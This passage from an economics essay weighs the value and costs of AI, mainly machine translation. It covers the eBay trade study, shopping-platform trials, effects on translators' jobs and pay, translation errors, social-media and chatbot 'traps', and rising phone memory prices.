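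There are good reasons to expect AI developers to keep only a small share of the value they create. Rivals copy each other's advances within months, some give their models away, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. Harford compares this to the history of glass. Venice forbade its glassmakers to leave, on pain of death, to protect their trade secrets. Some left anyway, the knowledge spread, and glass bottles are now cheap enough to throw away after use.

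But AI differs from the average postwar innovation in ways that could raise the share of the gain that developers keep. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can try, and a user whose chatbot holds years of notes and habits may not want to switch. If memory and AI chips stay scarce, chip makers could also collect much of the gain that developers don't keep, which a study of developers alone would not count.

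The developers' plans don't fit a share of 2.2 percent. That share of $172 billion in consumer surplus would give them less than $4 billion a year of extra profit from American consumers. Anthropic alone has commitments of about $895 billion, so it must expect far larger gains, mainly from businesses, or a much larger share of them. Investors in internet companies made a similar bet before the dotcom crash. Harford reports Nordhaus's calculation, from just after the crash, that those companies' share prices had made sense only if they could keep about 90 percent of the value they created.

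A low share is good for today's users but can hurt future ones. Harford points out that although people will write songs for almost nothing, nobody will pay for an expensive research programme without some hope of profit.

### What the surveys show about translation

When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab asked people what they used AI for, it grouped translation with editing, writing and summarising. About 54 percent of respondents ticked that category. They didn't value AI significantly more than other respondents did, after the economists allowed for how often people used AI and what else they used it for. Translation wasn't among the eight categories that Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued in 2019.

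The survey may understate the value of translation. Most people who ticked the box probably use AI to polish emails, and their answers would hide those of the few who depend on it to read their post. Respondents asked to give up only chatbots would also keep their other free translation apps. Suppose a tenant uses ChatGPT and Google Translate interchangeably to read letters from a landlord. The tenant might give up either one for $1 a month, but want $50 to give up both. Adding the answers to separate questions about each app would give $2 and miss the other $48.

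A better experiment would offer people money to give up all machine translation for a month, and would block the apps and websites on the phones of those who accepted. It would need a large sample spread over the year, because the same person might give up translation for nothing in March but want $80 during an August holiday in Japan. It would also need enough recent immigrants, who may depend on translation more than anyone yet accept less money to give it up because they are poor. The difference between Norway and Romania in the Facebook experiment may partly reflect the same effect.

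Existing surveys allow a rough check on the estimate that free translation, priced at what human translators charge, is worth about $100 a month to each of Google's billion users. The average American AI user wants $124.50 to give up AI for everything, and the median user wants $11.48. It is hard to believe that the average translation user gets $100 a month from translation alone, when most of the world is poorer than the United States. If the average were $1 a month, Google's free translation would be worth $12 billion a year to its users, and at $10 a month it would be worth $120 billion.

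## What changed where AI translation and other AI services were introduced?

Surveys can show what people think AI is worth to them, but not whether they buy, learn or earn more because of it. To find that out, researchers look at what happened after a company introduced a service. A simple before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because a shop that starts translating its listings in October will probably sell more in December, but would have done so anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the service, so researchers look for other people or countries whose experience can stand in for it.

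### eBay's new translator

In 2014 the online marketplace eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own translation software for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America, who use eBay's American site. The software translates their Spanish searches into English and the titles of matching items into Spanish. eBay switched searches to the new software in May and titles in July.

eBay's new translation software improved a service that shoppers already had. For the 500 most common searches, at least two of three linguists accepted 91.4 percent of the new software's translations and 84.4 percent of Bing's. For example, Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while eBay's software gave "women's clothing".

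*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) uses the switch to measure how much an improvement in translation increases trade. The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose American sellers ship 100,000 items a month to Latin America before the switch and 130,000 after it, while shipments to other countries grow by 10 percent. Without the switch, shipments to Latin America would presumably have grown by 10 percent too, to 110,000. The new translator therefore accounts for the other 20,000 items, an increase of 18 percent over 110,000.

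The economists made this comparison for many countries and months at once by fitting an equation:

log(exports) = β × (new translator) + exchange rate + country + month + error

"New translator" is 1 for a Spanish-speaking Latin American country after the switch and 0 otherwise. The country term accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Canada buying more than Peru, and the month term accounts for anything that affects every country, such as Christmas. The economists estimated β, the effect of the translator, at 0.175. They reported this as 17.5 percent, though a difference of 0.175 in logarithms is an increase of 19 percent.

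The estimate depends on the comparison group, the unit and the period:

| Comparison group | Exports measured in | Six months before and after | Twelve months before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay exports to other countries | Items | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| eBay exports to other countries | Dollars | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| All American exports to the same Latin American countries | Dollars | 11.8% | 13.3% |
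| eBay exports to Brazil | Items | 20.3% | 55.3% |

The third row addresses a weakness in the first two. If a seller has only one coat and the translator helps sell it to Mexico, nobody in China can buy it. The translator has then reduced exports to China, so the comparison overstates its effect. eBay accounts for only about 1.4 percent of American exports of the kinds of products it sells, so its sales can't change the national total much.

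Brazil was probably a poor guide to what would have happened in Mexico or Chile without the new translation system, because it was sliding into recession at the time. It seems a natural comparison because Brazilians speak Portuguese and didn't get the system, but using it implausibly implies that a slightly better translator raised exports by 55 percent in a year.

### Longer titles, cheaper goods and newer buyers

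Something else could have raised sales in Latin America in 2014, such as more advertising by eBay. The economists checked whether more people there had opened accounts and found no significant change. This is weak evidence against an advertising effect, because the margin of error included a rise of more than 20 percent, and advertising can also bring back existing customers.

Comparing products by title length is a better test, because a better translator should help most when there is more to translate, whereas an advertising campaign should raise sales regardless of title length. The effect was 1.3 percentage points larger for each additional word in the title. However, long titles are probably more common for some products, such as clothing, and demand for those products could have grown for unrelated reasons.

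The effect was also larger for cheap goods. Exports of items under $10 rose by 19.3 percent, compared with about 13.4 percent for items of $200 or more. The economists reason that a bad translation takes the same effort to work out whatever the item's price, so it is more likely to deter people from buying a cheap one. Buyers who had spent less than $2,500 on eBay in the previous year increased their purchases by 17.6 percent, and bigger spenders by 11.5 percent. Experienced buyers may know more English or already use another translation tool.

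After eBay introduced the system in Europe in July 2014, British and Irish exports to France, Italy and Spain rose by about 14 percent relative to their exports elsewhere. The effects were again larger for less experienced buyers. A wave of new online shoppers buying cheap clothes could explain much of the earlier result without translation, but to explain both results it would have to have happened in Europe too. Translation is the simplest explanation for both, although the size of the effect is less certain.

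eBay supplied the data, and its rules limited which summary statistics the economists could publish. The working paper therefore gives percentages but not the number of items exported or their value. It also notes that at least one of its authors had disclosed a financial relationship of potential relevance. None of this means the result is wrong, but eBay had an interest in showing that its software increased trade, and outsiders can't check the calculation without its data.

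### Why 17.5 percent became 10.9

The published version, *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019), puts the increase at 10.9 percent. Neither its abstract nor MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, which describes the published results, says why the estimate changed, so any explanation is partly a guess.

The 10.9 percent increase is probably a count of items, like the 17.5 percent, and not a measure in dollars, which gave lower estimates in the working paper. The evidence is a comparison the economists made with distance. The working paper used an earlier finding that cutting distance by 10 percent raises eBay trade by 3.51 percent in dollars, so a 13.1 percent increase was like cutting distances by 37.3 percent. For the published version, Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the effect was like making the world 26 percent smaller.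 If the conversion was the same, exports in dollars rose by about 9.1 percent, which is less than the 10.9 percent reported.

It seems more likely that the first estimate was too high. The working paper's monthly estimates average about 9 percent in the first six months of the new system and about −1 percent in the six months before it, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't explain why this is so far below their 17.5 percent estimate, but a revision that removed the discrepancy could easily have produced an estimate near 10.9 percent.

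The monthly estimates also show a delay. The effect was only about 5 percent in each of the first four months, too small to distinguish from zero, and reached 28 percent in the twelfth. According to the economists, sellers didn't start offering more items abroad until after the first three months. Part of the later increase therefore comes from a wider choice of goods, and a study that stopped after three months might have found no effect.

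The 10.9 percent is the better figure to quote because it is the researchers' later estimate and was peer-reviewed. It still isn't exact, as ChannelX's *eBay artificial intelligence tool sees cross-border sales boosts* (2019) reports that the study acknowledges possible bias from marketing and economic conditions. Brynjolfsson was comfortable saying that better translation caused the increase, but he warned against expecting similar results from AI elsewhere. eBay had to change little besides the software, while many businesses would first have to reorganise their work.

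### From extra exports to benefit

The 10.9 percent increase in exports measures sales, not how much better off people are. If a woman in Lima buys a coat from an American seller for $30 instead of an equally good one from a local shop for $32, American exports rise by $30, but she gains only $2. The American seller makes a profit on the coat, and the local shop loses the profit it would have made. If no local shop sold such a coat, her gain could be much larger, but eBay's sales records would look the same.

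The working paper has a simple model that helps here. A buyer's surplus is

w − p − s

where w is the buyer's willingness to pay, p is the price and s is the cost of searching for the item in a foreign language. Better translation lowers s. To a buyer, a fall of $1 in s is as good as a fall of $1 in price, so economists could work out how much s fell if they knew how strongly buyers respond to prices.

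For example, suppose Latin Americans buy 1 million items a year from American sellers at $30 each, and better translation raises this to 1,109,000. If a 1 percent price cut would raise purchases by 2 percent, the better translation had the same effect as a price cut of 5.45 percent, or about $1.64. Each of the original million purchases is then worth another $1.64 to its buyer. The 109,000 new purchases add about half as much each on average, because the gain ranges from nearly $1.64 for buyers who were almost ready to buy before to almost nothing for those who only just decided to. The total gain is about $1.7 million.

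| Increase in purchases from a 1% price cut | Better translation is worth as much as a price cut of | Extra sales | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.27 | $3.27 million | $3.4 million |
| 2% | $1.64 | $3.27 million | $1.7 million |
| 5% | $0.65 | $3.27 million | $0.7 million |

The same increase in sales can therefore come with very different gains. If buyers respond strongly to small savings, a tiny improvement in translation can explain the increase, and each buyer gains little. In every row, about 95 percent of the gain comes from purchases people would have made anyway, and export figures don't measure that part.

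The buyers' gain needs no further deduction for sales taken from other shops, as long as those shops keep their prices the same, because the woman in Lima already took the $32 coat into account when she decided what the American one was worth to her. But the American sellers' extra profit may be mostly other shops' loss. A full account would subtract those losses and the cost of building and running the software. It would also include effects on people outside the transaction, such as translators. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports that translator employment fell in American areas that adopted Google Translate more heavily.

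Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that buyers gained more than sellers, because the average price of exported items fell. Their estimates for the number of items exported and their dollar value imply a drop of about 4 percent, which they think may be due to competition among American sellers. But exports of cheap items grew fastest, and that lowers the average even if no seller cuts a price. Comparing the prices of identical items before and after the switch would show how much buyers saved.

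### Random trials at an online retailer

Comparing countries always leaves some doubt about what else differed between them. A company can avoid this problem by choosing at random which customers get a new service. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven such experiments from 2023 and 2024 at an unnamed large international shopping platform.

One of them resembles the eBay case but uses generative AI. For nine days each, shoppers searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish got either the platform's basic translation or an AI system that also tried to work out what they meant. About 1.85 million people took part. Those with the AI system spent 2.9 percent more, an extra 6.5 cents each. The standard error was 3.1 cents, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 6 percent. Shoppers with the AI system were 1.2 percent more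 likely to buy something, but the average amount spent per buyer didn't change significantly.

This is well below eBay's 10.9 percent, but the two figures can't be compared directly. The languages were different, shoppers had only nine days to respond, and sellers had no time to offer more goods. As at eBay, the experiment measured the effect of improving translation, so it doesn't show how much shoppers would lose without any translation.

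The experiment gives limited evidence of the search costs that the eBay model assumes. Shoppers with the AI system looked at about 1.5 percent fewer products before buying, though this finding is less certain than the increase in sales. Across the platform's experiments, shoppers who had bought less in the past gained more, which agrees with the eBay result.

Fang and colleagues convert the result for search into $2.63 per shopper per year, and estimate that search and three other uses of AI together bring $4.63 to $5.18 of "incremental value". This is extra spending, without subtracting the cost of the goods, the cost of the AI, or any reduction in shoppers' other spending. To get $2.63, they assume that a typical shopper keeps searching, and responding in the same way, in every nine-day period of the year.

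The researchers recognise that AI could raise sales by persuading people to buy the wrong things, so they looked at returns and reviews, and found no sign that either got worse. This is reassuring, but many people won't bother to return a disappointing $10 item to another country. Two of the five authors worked as consultants for the platform during the project, and another was its employee.

### Patents and a cancer booklet

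Translation can also spread knowledge, which sales figures would mostly miss. In September 2013 Google added Chinese patent applications, translated into English, to its searchable patent database. Buettner, Firat and Raiteri (2022), in *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, compared these applications with patents that Google translated only in 2016, and found that American inventors' patents began to cite the earlier group more. The later group is a good comparison because Google eventually translated those patents too. But an extra citation might mean that an inventor learned something useful, or only that someone checking for similar inventions had more documents to search. Putting a dollar value on the citations would require knowing which inventions would not exist, or would have come later, without the translations.

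In health care, a translation must first help patients understand. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) tested this in London with adults who preferred to get medical information in Bengali or Sylheti. They randomly gave each participant either a professional Bengali translation of a booklet about treating myeloma, a blood cancer, or an unedited one from Google Translate. The participants were healthy volunteers who imagined they were helping a friend or relative with the disease.

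The researchers wanted readers to understand that the treatment would not cure the disease but could extend life and improve its quality. Only 10 of the 61 people who read the machine translation understood this, and only 9 of the 60 who read the professional one. But independent assessors, who didn't know which translation was which, found 11 errors in the machine translation that were serious enough to change the meaning or make the text unusable, and one in the professional translation.

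The test does not show that machine translation is as good as a professional's for this purpose. It included so few people that either version could be better by more than ten percentage points. Most readers also missed the main message whichever version they had, so the test could hardly detect a difference in quality. On a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure the disease completely, only 39 percent of the machine group and 48 percent of the professional group answered correctly, when guessing would get about half the answers right.

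Nobody in the study received the booklet only in English, so the study also doesn't show whether either translation helped. Valuing the machine translation at its replacement cost would be hard to defend here, since even after reading the professional translation, 51 of 60 people didn't know the most important fact.

A second part of the study had a better result. In a simulated consultation with a doctor and an interpreter, 27 of 45 people given a professionally translated, bilingual consent form understood the aim of treatment, compared with 16 of 46 given the form only in English. This part did include an untranslated comparison, and translation clearly helped. The difference may be partly due to the format, because people could read the form while someone explained it. A hospital deciding how to use a cheap translator would learn more from a third group with a machine-translated form.

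### Who gains from AI in customer support?

Customer support is a useful comparison because researchers can measure the work directly. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents whose company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. It compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, and less skilled agents gained the most.

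The 15 percent doesn't show who receives the gain. If an agent costs $20 an hour and solves two problems an hour, each problem costs $10. With the assistant, the agent solves 2.3 an hour, at about $8.70 each. If wages and the price of the service stay the same, the company keeps the $1.30 saved on each problem, minus what it pays for the AI. If the agent's pay rises to $23 an hour, the agent gets the whole gain. If competition forces the company to charge less, its customers benefit. They may also gain from shorter waits, even if they pay nothing for support.

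Agents could also lose. If the number of customer problems stays the same, the company needs about 13 percent fewer hours from agents. If beginners with AI can do nearly as well as veterans, the company has less reason to pay extra for experience. At first, the company probably keeps most of the saving, because it can raise output immediately without raising wages. How much it keeps later depends on its competitors and on how easily agents can find other work.

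The shopping platform's support experiments compared customers instead of agents. In one, customers with questions before buying got either an AI chatbot or a message that no help was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent, the largest effect in any of the seven experiments. In another, customers served by AI that could pass difficult questions to a person spent 11.5 percent more than those served only by people, though the statistical evidence is weaker. The first figure includes the value of having any help at all, so the second is a better guide for a company that already employs support staff.

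In another experiment, about 200,000 customers who didn't speak English contacted English-speaking support agents in the Philippines, and some of these customers got live AI translation. The platform's own analysts reported that translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2 percent, but didn't say whether the result was statistically significant. The customers who got translation probably gained, since the alternative was help in English. But Fang and colleagues mention that agents who speak the customers' own languages cost roughly three times as much. A company that replaces such agents with English-speaking ones and AI translation saves about two-thirds of its labour costs, but its customers could get worse service than before.

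## What costs do market figures and user valuations leave out?

When a company uses AI translation to cut its support costs, its accounts show the saving but not what happens to the agents it dismisses or to a customer who acts on a wrong answer. A survey of AI users would probably miss both too, because respondents report what AI is worth to them, not what other people lose from it. These losses are hard to add up, though, since part of what one person loses often goes to another.

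### Translators' jobs and pay

The Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Translator employment did worse in areas where people used Google Translate more. In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey puts the total effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. Many of these jobs were never created, so the figure is not a count of dismissals.

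Areas with many immigrants may use Google Translate more and also need more or fewer translators than other places, regardless of the software. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but shouldn't otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both supported the result. The total of 28,000 is less certain than the direction of the effect, partly because translators can work from anywhere. If a firm in Ohio stops hiring a translator who lives in Texas, a comparison of local areas will miss the connection.

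The study also found that employers in areas with heavy use of machine translation advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering. A count of translators wouldn't include the loss to a bilingual receptionist who no longer earns extra for speaking Spanish.

According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010 and then almost stopped growing. In the past five years it has dropped markedly, and translators' share of all employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak. For the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy. These figures cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse, since the number of new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell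 by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

That last figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed. But careful comparisons of earlier changes also found declines in translation work. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that human translators on a large online marketplace completed fewer jobs after Google switched to neural translation in 2016 and 2017. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a fall of 13 to 20 percent in routine translation jobs, based on language pairs that Google Translate reached at different times.

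Many of the translators who still have work are now paid to correct machine translations, which the industry calls post-editing. One subtitle translator told the Financial Times that a big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. To earn as much per hour as before, he would have to work more than three times as fast. Another translator said that checking machine output properly is two or three times harder than translating, because it means reading both texts closely at once. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people replace them.

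Headcounts miss these costs. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a newspaper report on whether AI is taking translators' jobs, says that about 6.87 million people work in translation in China and that the number is growing by 0.9 percent a year. Yet four Chinese translators interviewed in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describe common rates of 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, down from 350 to 500 in the past. The higher range seems to be what top-quality work paid in 2017, so the comparison exaggerates the fall, and the pandemic and the departure of foreign firms also reduced demand. One of the four, who owns a medical translation company, can now charge 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, up from 3,500 in 2017. Beginners are worst off, because most of the cheap, simple jobs that used to give them experience have gone.

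Losing that training could also hurt customers in 10 or 20 years, when today's experts retire. No current price reflects this, except perhaps experts' rising fees.

Working conditions can get worse without any change in pay. Thompson (2026) reports in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* that employees of the interpreting company LanguageLine Solutions complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. If an interpreter earns the same for a more exhausting hour, her producer surplus has fallen, but neither her payslip nor her employer's revenue shows it.

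The best reply is that new jobs appear as old ones disappear. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) finds that the cheaper end of the translation market is under threat but that technology jobs in the language industry are doing fairly well. Across all occupations, Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed American adults. About 3 percent had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 percent had moved into roles that AI created and 9 percent had received promotions connected with AI. But because the poll covered only employed people, it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

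### When is a lost wage a loss to everyone?

Suppose customers pay a translator $50,000 a year. If they find out that the translator would do the same work for $40,000, and cut the pay to that, the translator loses $10,000 and they gain $10,000. This is a pure transfer. Now suppose instead that they replace the translator with software that costs $2,000 to run and does the work equally well, which saves them $48,000. The effect on everyone together then depends on what the translator does next:

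| What happens | Customers | Translator | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator does the same work for $40,000 | +$10,000 | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Software takes over and translator finds a job at $35,000 | +$48,000 | −$15,000 | +$33,000 |
| Software takes over and translator is out of work for a year | +$48,000 | −$50,000 | −$2,000 |

The second row has a large net gain because the translator now produces something else worth $35,000, while customers still get their translations. In the last row nobody gets any extra output, and society has paid $2,000 for software to do what an idle person could have done. The free time may be worth something to the translator, but long unemployment harms people beyond a year's lost pay. Retraining adds a real cost too, because the teacher's and student's time could have gone into something else. Unemployment benefit just moves part of the loss to taxpayers.

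Post-editing can cause both kinds of loss. If an agency pays half as much per page and the translator can do twice as many pages without more effort, nobody loses. If the work is just as slow and more tiring, the lower rate is a transfer to the agency or its customers, and the extra strain is a loss that no one else gains from.

Total surplus is $33,000 higher in the table's second row whether or not anyone compensates the translator. Customers could pay the translator $15,000 and still be well ahead, and economists often treat a change that passes this test as an improvement in efficiency. But the test requires only that the winners be able to pay. In practice, the winners are thousands of customers who each save a little, and no one collects compensation from them.

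Translators' losses can easily disappear in a total. If each of the 28,000 missing jobs left someone $15,000 a year worse off, the loss would be $420 million a year, or about $1.25 per American. Cheaper and free translation very probably brings the average American more than $1.25 of benefit a year, which would outweigh that loss. The $15,000 is an assumption. It may be too high for people who never trained as translators and went into another career, and far too low for a 55-year-old subtitler whose rate has dropped by 70 percent.

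### Mistakes and who pays for them

In the London trial of a cancer booklet, assessors counted serious translation errors but couldn't measure harm, because the readers were healthy volunteers. General warnings are even harder to turn into a cost. *Not lost in translation*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says machine translation could improve welfare but poses new threats because its accuracy remains low. The paper's data on translation jobs end in 2019, so its warning doesn't describe current systems.

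In a more recent assessment quoted by 樊, Peng Tianyang, who heads a graduate school of translation in Beijing, says that AI still handles specialist terms poorly, along with languages with little text to learn from. He trains translators for a living, so he has reason to stress the software's limits, but he also reports that Chinese companies deliver almost 30 percent of translation jobs with no human involvement. Those companies evidently find the quality acceptable, although the people who have to rely on the text may not.

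The cost of errors depends on what readers would have had otherwise. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 patients a one-page letter about their own treatment. The numbers here are invented:

| Letter | Cost of translation | Patients who misunderstand it |
|---|---|---|
| English only | $0 | 300 |
| Machine translation | $0 | 100 |
| Professional translation | $80,000 | 40 |

The machine causes 60 more misunderstandings than professional translation but 200 fewer than English only. A clinic with no translation budget should therefore use the machine, but a clinic that already pays professionals should keep them if the average misunderstanding does more than about $1,330 of harm ($80,000 divided by 60). Misunderstanding a reminder to bring an insurance card probably does less harm than that, but misunderstanding the dose of a blood thinner could easily do more.

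However, comparing machine translation with English only can make it look too good. A patient who can't read a letter may phone the clinic or ask a niece, but one who has a fluent but wrong translation has no reason to ask anyone. In an asylum case, a mistranslated date could make an honest applicant's account look inconsistent, and both the applicant and the official might fail to realise that the software was at fault.

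A clinic that dismisses its translators saves the whole $80,000 but bears only part of the harm, unless patients sue. If a wrong dose puts a patient in hospital, GDP rises because it includes the cost of the treatment. A patient answering a willingness-to-accept (WTA) survey would probably leave the error out because they never found out about it.

The alternative can also change as more people use the technology. Suppose a hospital employs an interpreter until most patients start bringing translation apps, then cuts the job. Patients would want much more money to give up their apps, because there is no interpreter to go back to. A survey would show this as a rise in the app's value, although the app is no better and patients without phones are worse off, since they have lost the interpreter and have no app to replace it.

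### Paying for everyone to quit

A person's valuation can be misleading even when it is honest. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) first asked more than 1,000 American college students the usual question, which is how much money they would want for deactivating their own TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. A randomly drawn offer then decided whether the deal went ahead, so it was best to answer honestly.

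The researchers then changed what other people would do. In one version, they would also pay other participating students at the same university to deactivate. In another, they would deactivate every participant's account, including the respondent's own, and the respondent could either demand money for this or pay to make it happen. The average answers were:

| | Quitting alone | Quitting while others are offered money to quit | Everyone quitting |
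|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok users | Want $55 | Want $39 | Would pay $24 |
| Instagram users | Want $47 | Want $37 | Would pay $6 |

Economists would expect the drop from $55 to $39, because a social network is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The last column is more surprising, as it shows that TikTok users would, on average, pay to have the app removed for everyone, including themselves.

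These answers are consistent. Suppose four weeks in a world without TikTok are worth $0 to a student. If the student would pay $24 to get to that world, the present situation, in which everyone uses TikTok, is worth −$24. Being the only one to quit is $55 worse, at −$79. The student therefore keeps using the app, because −$24 is better than −$79, but still wishes it didn't exist. For 1,000 such students, the standard method would give a benefit of $55,000, even though they would pay a total of $24,000 to have the app gone.

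Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The standard method goes wrong because it assumes that other people's use doesn't harm non-users. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83 percent would pay something to have it deactivated on campus. Users most often said they stayed on for fear of missing out, which 76 percent of Instagram users and 40 percent of TikTok users named as their main motive.

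The mass deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of students at a university signed up, and participants who doubted it would happen might have exaggerated their valuations because they didn't expect to pay. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants put the chance at about 45 percent for Instagram. But those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the result. A general dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain it either, because the same experiment with map apps found a large positive value, and only 5 percent of respondents wanted a world without those apps.

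The experiment is strong evidence that traps exist, but weaker evidence that TikTok's value is −$24 rather than, say, −$5. By the money measure, 60 percent of TikTok users would be better off without the platform, but only 33 percent said so when asked directly. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 percent, respectively. College students may also care more than older people about what their friends are doing, so the sums may differ for older users.

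Someone may also regret a habit because it is addictive. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) write that many people spend more time on social media than they would like. They estimate that addiction accounts for about a third of use, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). Someone with a compulsive habit would want to cut down even if all their friends stayed online. They might still demand a lot of money to stop tomorrow, as a smoker would, so a high WTA can partly measure how unpleasant it is to quit.

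This affects the Facebook valuations behind GDP-B, which come from people quitting while their friends stayed. It may also affect the Stanford estimate of $172 billion for AI, because the survey asked each person about giving up AI on their own. A student might have wanted $100 a month to give up a chatbot because it was useful, or because 30 classmates would still have one.

### Chatbots at school and work

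Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, tested part of this with 1,992 parents of teenagers. Each parent said how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child's education if 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. For one parent in 100, the researchers carried out the answer given for the percentage closest to the real one.

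Parents were willing to pay $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of AI use by other teenagers. As use rose from 20 to 80 percent, the amount they would pay rose by about $11, or more than 60 percent. The subscription was the same in every case, so the increase isn't due to a better product. Parents also didn't seem to take popularity as a sign of quality. In follow-up experiments, telling them that more teenagers used AI didn't significantly change how good they thought it was.

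The researchers also told some parents about a field experiment in Turkey, in which high school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did 17 percent worse in mathematics once they lost it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but were willing to pay just as much for the subscription. However, 57 percent of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44 percent of other parents. Some said they let their own child use it only to keep up.

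This looks like the social media trap, but the evidence is weaker because the crucial question, about a world without AI in schools, involved no real money, so there is no equivalent of the $24. Peers matter, but they don't account for most of the value. If $11 is an increase of a little over 60 percent, parents would pay almost $18 when 20 percent of other teenagers use AI and about $29 when 80 percent do. Slightly more than half of respondents failed a question about how the payments worked and couldn't continue, though this screening probably makes the remaining answers more reliable.

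All eight junior participants in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers in South Korea, recalled feeling the same pressure at university. One said that everyone else was using a chatbot and getting nearly perfect scores. Another wanted a ban but thought it couldn't be enforced. Grades make a trap likely because part of their value comes from being higher than other people's. If AI adds ten points to every essay, no one's rank changes, but a student who alone wrote without it would be at a disadvantage.

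But students also use chatbots to learn. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), based on a survey at a selective American college, found that 85.1 percent of students who used AI had it explain concepts to them. If these explanations help, a ban would most hurt the students who learn the most from them. The paper also warns against judging the benefit by how much students use AI, since they may misjudge how much it helps them. In the Turkish experiment, a version of the chatbot designed to guide students through a problem instead of solving it did little or no lasting harm, so the way a school uses AI may matter more than whether the school uses it at all.

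A trap for workers isn't necessarily a loss for society. Suppose every freelance translator starts using AI because the others do, competition halves their rates, and they all end up working faster for less money. They might gladly pay to go back, but their customers wouldn't, because they get cheaper translations. At school, no customer benefits when everyone's essay scores ten points higher. Work that is mainly about beating a rival is more like the school case. If two law firms each use AI to send the other twice as many documents, both firms will value it highly, but neither client will gain much.

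Ordinary translation is probably more like a map than like TikTok, because a tourist who translates a menu on a phone doesn't make other diners feel left out. The main exceptions are the cases above in which widespread use removes something else, such as the hospital interpreter or the extra pay for speaking Spanish.

### What phone buyers pay for AI

AI data centres need a lot of memory, as do phones and computers. The research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the production capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. It expects shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027.

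Forecasts like these change quickly. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a 16.7 percent fall for the year, compared with 14 percent in IDC's December forecast. But much of the decline has already happened. Shipments fell 22 percent in the third quarter, which *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (IDC, 2026) attributes mainly to memory costs.

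IDC's percentages imply an average phone price of about $455 in 2025, and so sales of about $576 billion. IDC expects sales of $650 billion in 2027. A market report would describe this 13 percent increase as growth, although people would get a quarter fewer phones.

The rise in the average price also overstates how much more a given phone costs. If a shop sells one phone for $150 and one for $750, the average is $450. If it stops selling the cheaper one, the average rises to $750, even though the other phone's price hasn't changed. IDC expects a similar shift worldwide, with the number of phones sold for under $200 falling from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. It expects individual brands' prices to rise by 10 to 30 percent. On 953 million phones, at the 2026 average of about $585, that would cost buyers an extra $56 billion to $167 billion a year.

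Most of that sum isn't a cost to the world as a whole, because chip makers and their suppliers receive it. For example, suppose factories can make 100 units of memory and sell them at $20 each to 100 phone buyers. Then a data centre buys 25 units, and the price has to rise to $60 before 25 phone buyers, who valued the memory at $40 on average, give up.

| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| 75 people who still buy a phone, each paying $40 more | −$3,000 |
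| 25 people who go without, each losing $20 of surplus | −$500 |
| Memory makers, who get $40 more for each of 100 units | +$4,000 |
| Data centre, which pays $60 for each of 25 units | Value of its memory, minus $1,500 |
| Everyone together | Value of the data centre's memory, minus $1,000 |

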